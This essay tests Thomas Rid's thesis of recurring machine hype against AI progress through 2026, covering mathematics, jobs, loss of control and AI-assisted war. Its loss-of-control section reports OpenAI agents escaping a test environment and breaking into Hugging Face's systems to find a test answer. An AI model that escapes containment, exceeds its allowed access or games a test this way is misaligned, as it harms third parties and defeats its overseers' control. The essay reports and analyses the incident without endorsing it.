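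Promises without dates cause similar trouble. They can't be shown to have failed, because believers can always say "not yet", while a sceptic can describe the same delay as another postponement. And if a myth can change form, any new enthusiasm for machines can pass for the old one.

To repair Rid's thesis, someone would have to write down each promise and its deadline before looking at the outcome. Garvy (2018), in *Broken Promises*, a history of American AI research from 1956 to 1996, treats a promise as an act that commits its maker to a future course of action. The maker can keep or break such a promise, but a myth belongs to no one, and nobody in particular was in a position to keep the promise of a free cyberspace. Garvy also describes a cycle in which busts have always followed booms in AI. That claim is easier to refute than Rid's because a single boom without a bust would disprove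 it.

Parts of Rid's book would pass such a test. He lists the steps of air defence: detect the bombers, track them, compute their coordinates and hit them at the right moment. The designers of SAGE inherited that list from 1940. For liberation by computer to pass the test too, he would need a similar list.

Rid's best reply is that his claim is about the effects of stories, whether or not they come true. The media historians Gabriele Balbi and Simone Natale, quoted in *Imagining the Internets* (2026), defend this kind of history in general terms, arguing that popular fears, speculations and imaginary narratives are part of the evidence for how people receive a technology. Rid's account of cyberspace is good history by this standard.

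Evidence could still count against this version of the claim, but only evidence about causes. If superpower rivalry would have produced the same computers and military commands whatever people imagined, the stories had very little effect. Rid would therefore have to show that people acted because of a story, not just that they repeated it.

The reply also undermines Rid's warning. If it doesn't matter whether the stories come true, the fall of the machines doesn't matter either, and readers can't infer from half a century of myths that the next promise will fail. A story that people act on may come true, sometimes because they acted on it. Winklmeier accepts this consequence. He argues that the internet functions as a myth and has neither utopian nor dystopian potential, since one person's utopia is another's dystopia. He admits that this leaves open what he considers the decisive question,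 how people want to live and with what technology. Rid, however, wants to study the stories neutrally while still judging them as a sceptic.

Arguments about AI run into the same difficulty. Compact's *AI and the Myth of the Machine* borrows a phrase from Lewis Mumford, a twentieth-century critic of technology, to question people who see advanced AI as a "promised land", including those who fear that humanity won't survive the journey. The forecasters reply that they are only extrapolating from observable trends. Calling their forecast a myth in the second sense doesn't answer them, because a forecast can inspire people and still be right. A critic who means that the forecast is false has to examine the trends.

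## Does the recurring-hype thesis survive the AI progress since 2016?

The thesis holds up as history as well as it did in 2016, because later progress doesn't change the fact that forecasts from 1965 failed to come true on time. It has become a much poorer guide to what happens next, because machines have since done much of what the cyberneticists expected, though decades late. Promises about work and war still look more or less as Rid's readers would expect.

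### What Rid has said about AI

Rid did not say that AI would fail, either in his 2016 interview with Lavinder or in a podcast that autumn. He told Lavinder that a technology's early phase, despite the exaggeration, brings the most daring ideas "and also the most impact", so he probably did not expect AI to come to nothing.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Thomas Rid on the 'Rise of the Machines'* (2016) summarises a podcast in which Rid said that the pioneers of cybernetics expected machines as intelligent as people very early on. He traced the singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, to cybernetic ideas of the 1960s. He said that people are always tempted to project their hopes and fears into machines, and that it helps to know about the machines' failures "in order to avoid history repeating itself".

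Kirkus Reviews gives a stronger version, saying that Rid "deplores" observers who keep predicting that computers will surpass the human brain. But the evidence it offers doesn't support the word "deplores". It quotes Ross Ashby, who wrote in 1948 that the brain is "an acting machine" which gets information and then does something about it. That is Ashby's view of what brains are for, and it doesn't settle what machines will be able to do. Rid may well find the forecasters tiresome, but in the podcast he only describes their forecasts as the latest in a long series.

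Rid sounded impressed by ChatGPT in 2023. At a Johns Hopkins briefing that September, he called it "a superpower" in the classroom that, like power in general, could serve good or bad ends, according to Humphries (2023) in *ChatGPT at SAIS*. One of his students told Humphries that Rid's introductory cybersecurity class was exploring how language models could supply technical knowledge the students lacked. His tone was warmer than the book's, but he was talking about teaching and still expressed both hope and fear, so the remark doesn't show that he had given up his argument.

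### Three claims in one

The recurring-hype thesis contains three claims, and each needs different evidence:

1. Past promises about machines failed on the schedule their makers gave.
2. People then moved the failed promises into the future.
3. Present promises will therefore fail too.

Rid makes the first two claims. He doesn't draw the conclusion about present promises, and his remark about avoiding a repetition would make little sense if failure were bound to repeat. But his present-tense wording makes it easy for readers to draw that conclusion, and Steed comes close to drawing it in a review in The Strategy Bridge.

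Lindsay shows a similar instinct about current AI in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, where he writes that excitement about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "white hot, and that makes me suspicious". He has good reason to be suspicious, because people define AGI in very different ways, from matching human intelligence to creating a new form of superintelligent life. Believers can therefore change what they are promising without anyone noticing, or declare victory early. The excitement itself is a weaker reason for suspicion, because people also get excited before real breakthroughs.

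Wiener's own forecasts support the claim that predicted dates get pushed back. Lloyd (2019) writes in *Norbert Wiener’s Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever* that many of the disasters Wiener predicted for the second half of the twentieth century are almost identical to those people now predict for the second half of the twenty-first. But Lloyd also notes that Wiener, like nearly every technologist of the 1950s, failed to foresee the computer revolution. In that respect, the experts' forecasts were too modest. Rid was writing about inflated promises and had no particular reason to collect modest ones that machines surpassed, so the run of failures in his book partly reflects which forecasts he looked for.

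### Thinking machines

When Rid dated the singularity to the 1960s, he was probably thinking of I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a 1965 essay, which Gizmodo quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving people far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first one in the twentieth century.

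Nobody did, so on its date the prediction failed. For decades afterwards it looked like a perfect specimen of Rid's pattern.

The recurring-hype thesis looks different now, at least in mathematics. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and the best AI model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier (QbitAI, "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", September 2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished strong models from one another.

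In "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. Both companies also supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Unlike a benchmark question, whose answer somebody already knows, this statement about the limits of calculation had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a larger table, both are sums of many such products. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find it quickly even for a big table. The permanent of a 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 billion billion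 products. VP ≠ VNP implies that no method of computing the permanent by additions and multiplications can keep the number of steps within a fixed power of the table's size.

Good's definition covers *all* intellectual activities, and proving theorems is only one. It is also one that favours machines, since a program can check a proof, while nobody has an equivalent for checking a diplomatic strategy or a novel. His prediction had therefore come true late and in part, which is still more than the thesis allows for. In Rid's account, the promise moves on and machines get no closer to fulfilling it. Here they came far closer than they were when newspapers used the phrase "thinking machine" for a device of Ashby's. Kirschenbaum describes that device as a black box engineered "to do exactly nothing", because its whole function was to return to balance when someone disturbed it.

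### The end of work

In the early 1960s, Alice Mary Hilton imagined plows that pull themselves. She promised an "era of cyberculture" in which machines would do the work and people would live in plenty. Wiener saw the same prospect as a threat, and by 1964, in *God and Golem, Inc*, he considered unemployment from automation no longer conjecture. By the end of the twentieth century, neither Hilton's plenty nor mass unemployment had come about.

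The promise has since come back in nearly its original form. Lindsay quotes Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, who foresees "an era of radical abundance". This is a much closer match than the one between Hilton and Stewart Brand, and about as clear a case as Rid could find of a promise being pushed into the future.

So far the evidence from workplaces is modest. "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young..." (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap does not measure unemployment, because it can open when firms stop hiring beginners for certain jobs and the beginners find others. "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people" (Banque de France, October 2026) similarly found that permanent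 hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment.

Hilton's plenty would have to show up as more output for less work. In "The AI Boom's Two Engines", the economist Jason Furman (November 2026) estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%. That gain came from construction, and a large bridge-building programme might also have produced it. Furman calls the signs that AI is making workers more productive "debatable and not large".

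The recurring-hype thesis holds up best on AI's economic effects. A believer in AI can reply that firms need years to reorganise around a new machine and that the effects are still coming. This may be true, but believers would have given the same reply in 1964.

### Loss of control

Fear of machines taking over runs through the book, and Wiener gave it an unusually precise form. A machine gets all its powers from its designer, but if it can learn, it may come to outplay the designer. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) describes how Wiener connected this with old stories in which someone gives a careless order to a powerful being and gets what he asked for. In Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a novice enchants a broom to do his chores and can't make it stop. In a 1960 *Science* article, Wiener drew the lesson that people must be sure they have given the machine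 "the purpose which we really desire".

Arthur Samuel of IBM disagreed. He replied that a machine "is not a genie" and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", as Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts. A newspaper that year reported IBM's reassurance that electronic brains were no threat to man's world. The argument was odd coming from Samuel, since he had written a draughts program that learned to play better than he did.

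By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." (October 2026). Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* discusses an incident during a test of two OpenAI models' ability to attack computers. The models got out of the closed environment built for the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes openly available AI models, where they found the answer they were looking for. Their supervisors plainly didn't want this, but the models did it to pass the test they had been set, much as the broom in Wiener's example of the sorcerer's apprentice kept fetching water because it had been told to.

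The nineteen published cases don't show how often such incidents happen, because they include only what OpenAI noticed and chose to disclose, and agents carry out a vast number of tasks without incident. They do show that Samuel was wrong about what a machine can produce. Wiener gave no date for his warning, so it can't be judged on timing. By late 2026 some machines had pursued the goals they were given by means nobody wanted, as he said they would, but they had not taken over anything. Machines broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in didn't depend on anyone's beliefs about machines. This is a problem for the view, which Kirschenbaum finds in the book, that the real danger is the myth of a takeover.

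### Automated war

The book follows automated war from British gunners who could not hit a bomber to a defence establishment that, according to Kirkus Reviews, looked forward to "efficient, nearly bloodless war". John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt gave an influential version of this hope in their 1993 article "Cyberwar Is Coming!", arguing that victory would depend less on who put the most capital, labour and technology on the battlefield than on who had the best information about it.

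No attack ever tested SAGE, but the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, did test the hope of automated war. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, and Foreign Policy's "How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare" (2026) explains that they used AI to pull intelligence together, help rank the targets and assemble the strikes. Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half, according to Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026). The old vision of automated war has come true in its speed and scale.

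One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and the cause is in dispute. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (Outlook India, September 2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike ("Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...", The Next Web, June 2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, and until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a machine identified the wrong building as a target or people failed to correct an old map.

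Arquilla himself does not think the speed brought victory. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) argues that strategic air power "failed yet again" in Iran, even with AI's help. He isn't quite taking back what he wrote in 1993, since someone can believe in better information and still doubt that bombing wins wars. But if he is right, the war closely fits Rid's pattern, because the machine worked but the large consequence did not follow.

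People are already discussing the next machine. Foreign Policy predicts "agentic warfare", in which AI systems act as well as advise, and expects armed forces to adopt such agents over the next few years for tasks from logistics to offensive cyber operations. This resembles the last step of the thesis, although better logistics is a much smaller promise than bloodless war.

### Postponed forecasts and changed machines

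A defender of the thesis can grant all the mathematics and still point out that the largest forecast has yet to come true. In "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is a somewhat easier standard than Good's, which was the cleverest person alive. Assuming the milestone comes this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, said 2047. Good had expected his machine before 2001, so the date has slipped by about half a century.

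This is the best defence available, but it is weaker than it seems. A distant forecast does not show that the date has been postponed. For that, a critic would need earlier answers from the same people showing that they kept moving the date back. Superforecasters are also poor stand-ins for the believers in Rid's book, who had a failing promise to defend. And the panel answered in April and May, before GPT-6 Astra's score in September and the proofs in November.

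The main objection to the thesis is that past failures are weak evidence that new promises will fail. Suppose someone treats Rid's seven narratives as seven promises, all of which failed. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next trial will succeed by adding one to the number of past successes and dividing by the number of trials plus two. It gives the eighth promise a chance of one in nine. That estimate applies only if the eighth case is the same sort of trial as the others, and the computers of the book's middle chapters had, as Kirkus puts it, less power than an iPhone. Their failure to think is very little evidence about what GPT-6 Astra can do. Anything hard that people eventually achieve also has a run of failures before it. A sceptic who relied on AI's 5% success rate on FrontierMath's hardest problems in July 2025 would have been badly wrong fourteen months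 later.

Believers have always said that the new machine is different, including when it was Ashby's black box, so novelty alone doesn't answer Rid. The objection works only because forecasters in 2026 can point to results, such as proofs that anyone with a copy of Lean can check, whereas Good had no machine that did even a small part of what he described.

The old failures remain better evidence about what happens after a machine works. Public-key encryption worked, but governments went on taxing people. AI found targets in Iran very quickly, but by Arquilla's account that did not win the war. Employers, armies and governments have changed far less since Hilton's day than computers have, so their long record of adopting new machines without being transformed is still some evidence. It would be much weaker evidence about a machine that could do most of the jobs inside those institutions,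 because none of the machines in Rid's book could.
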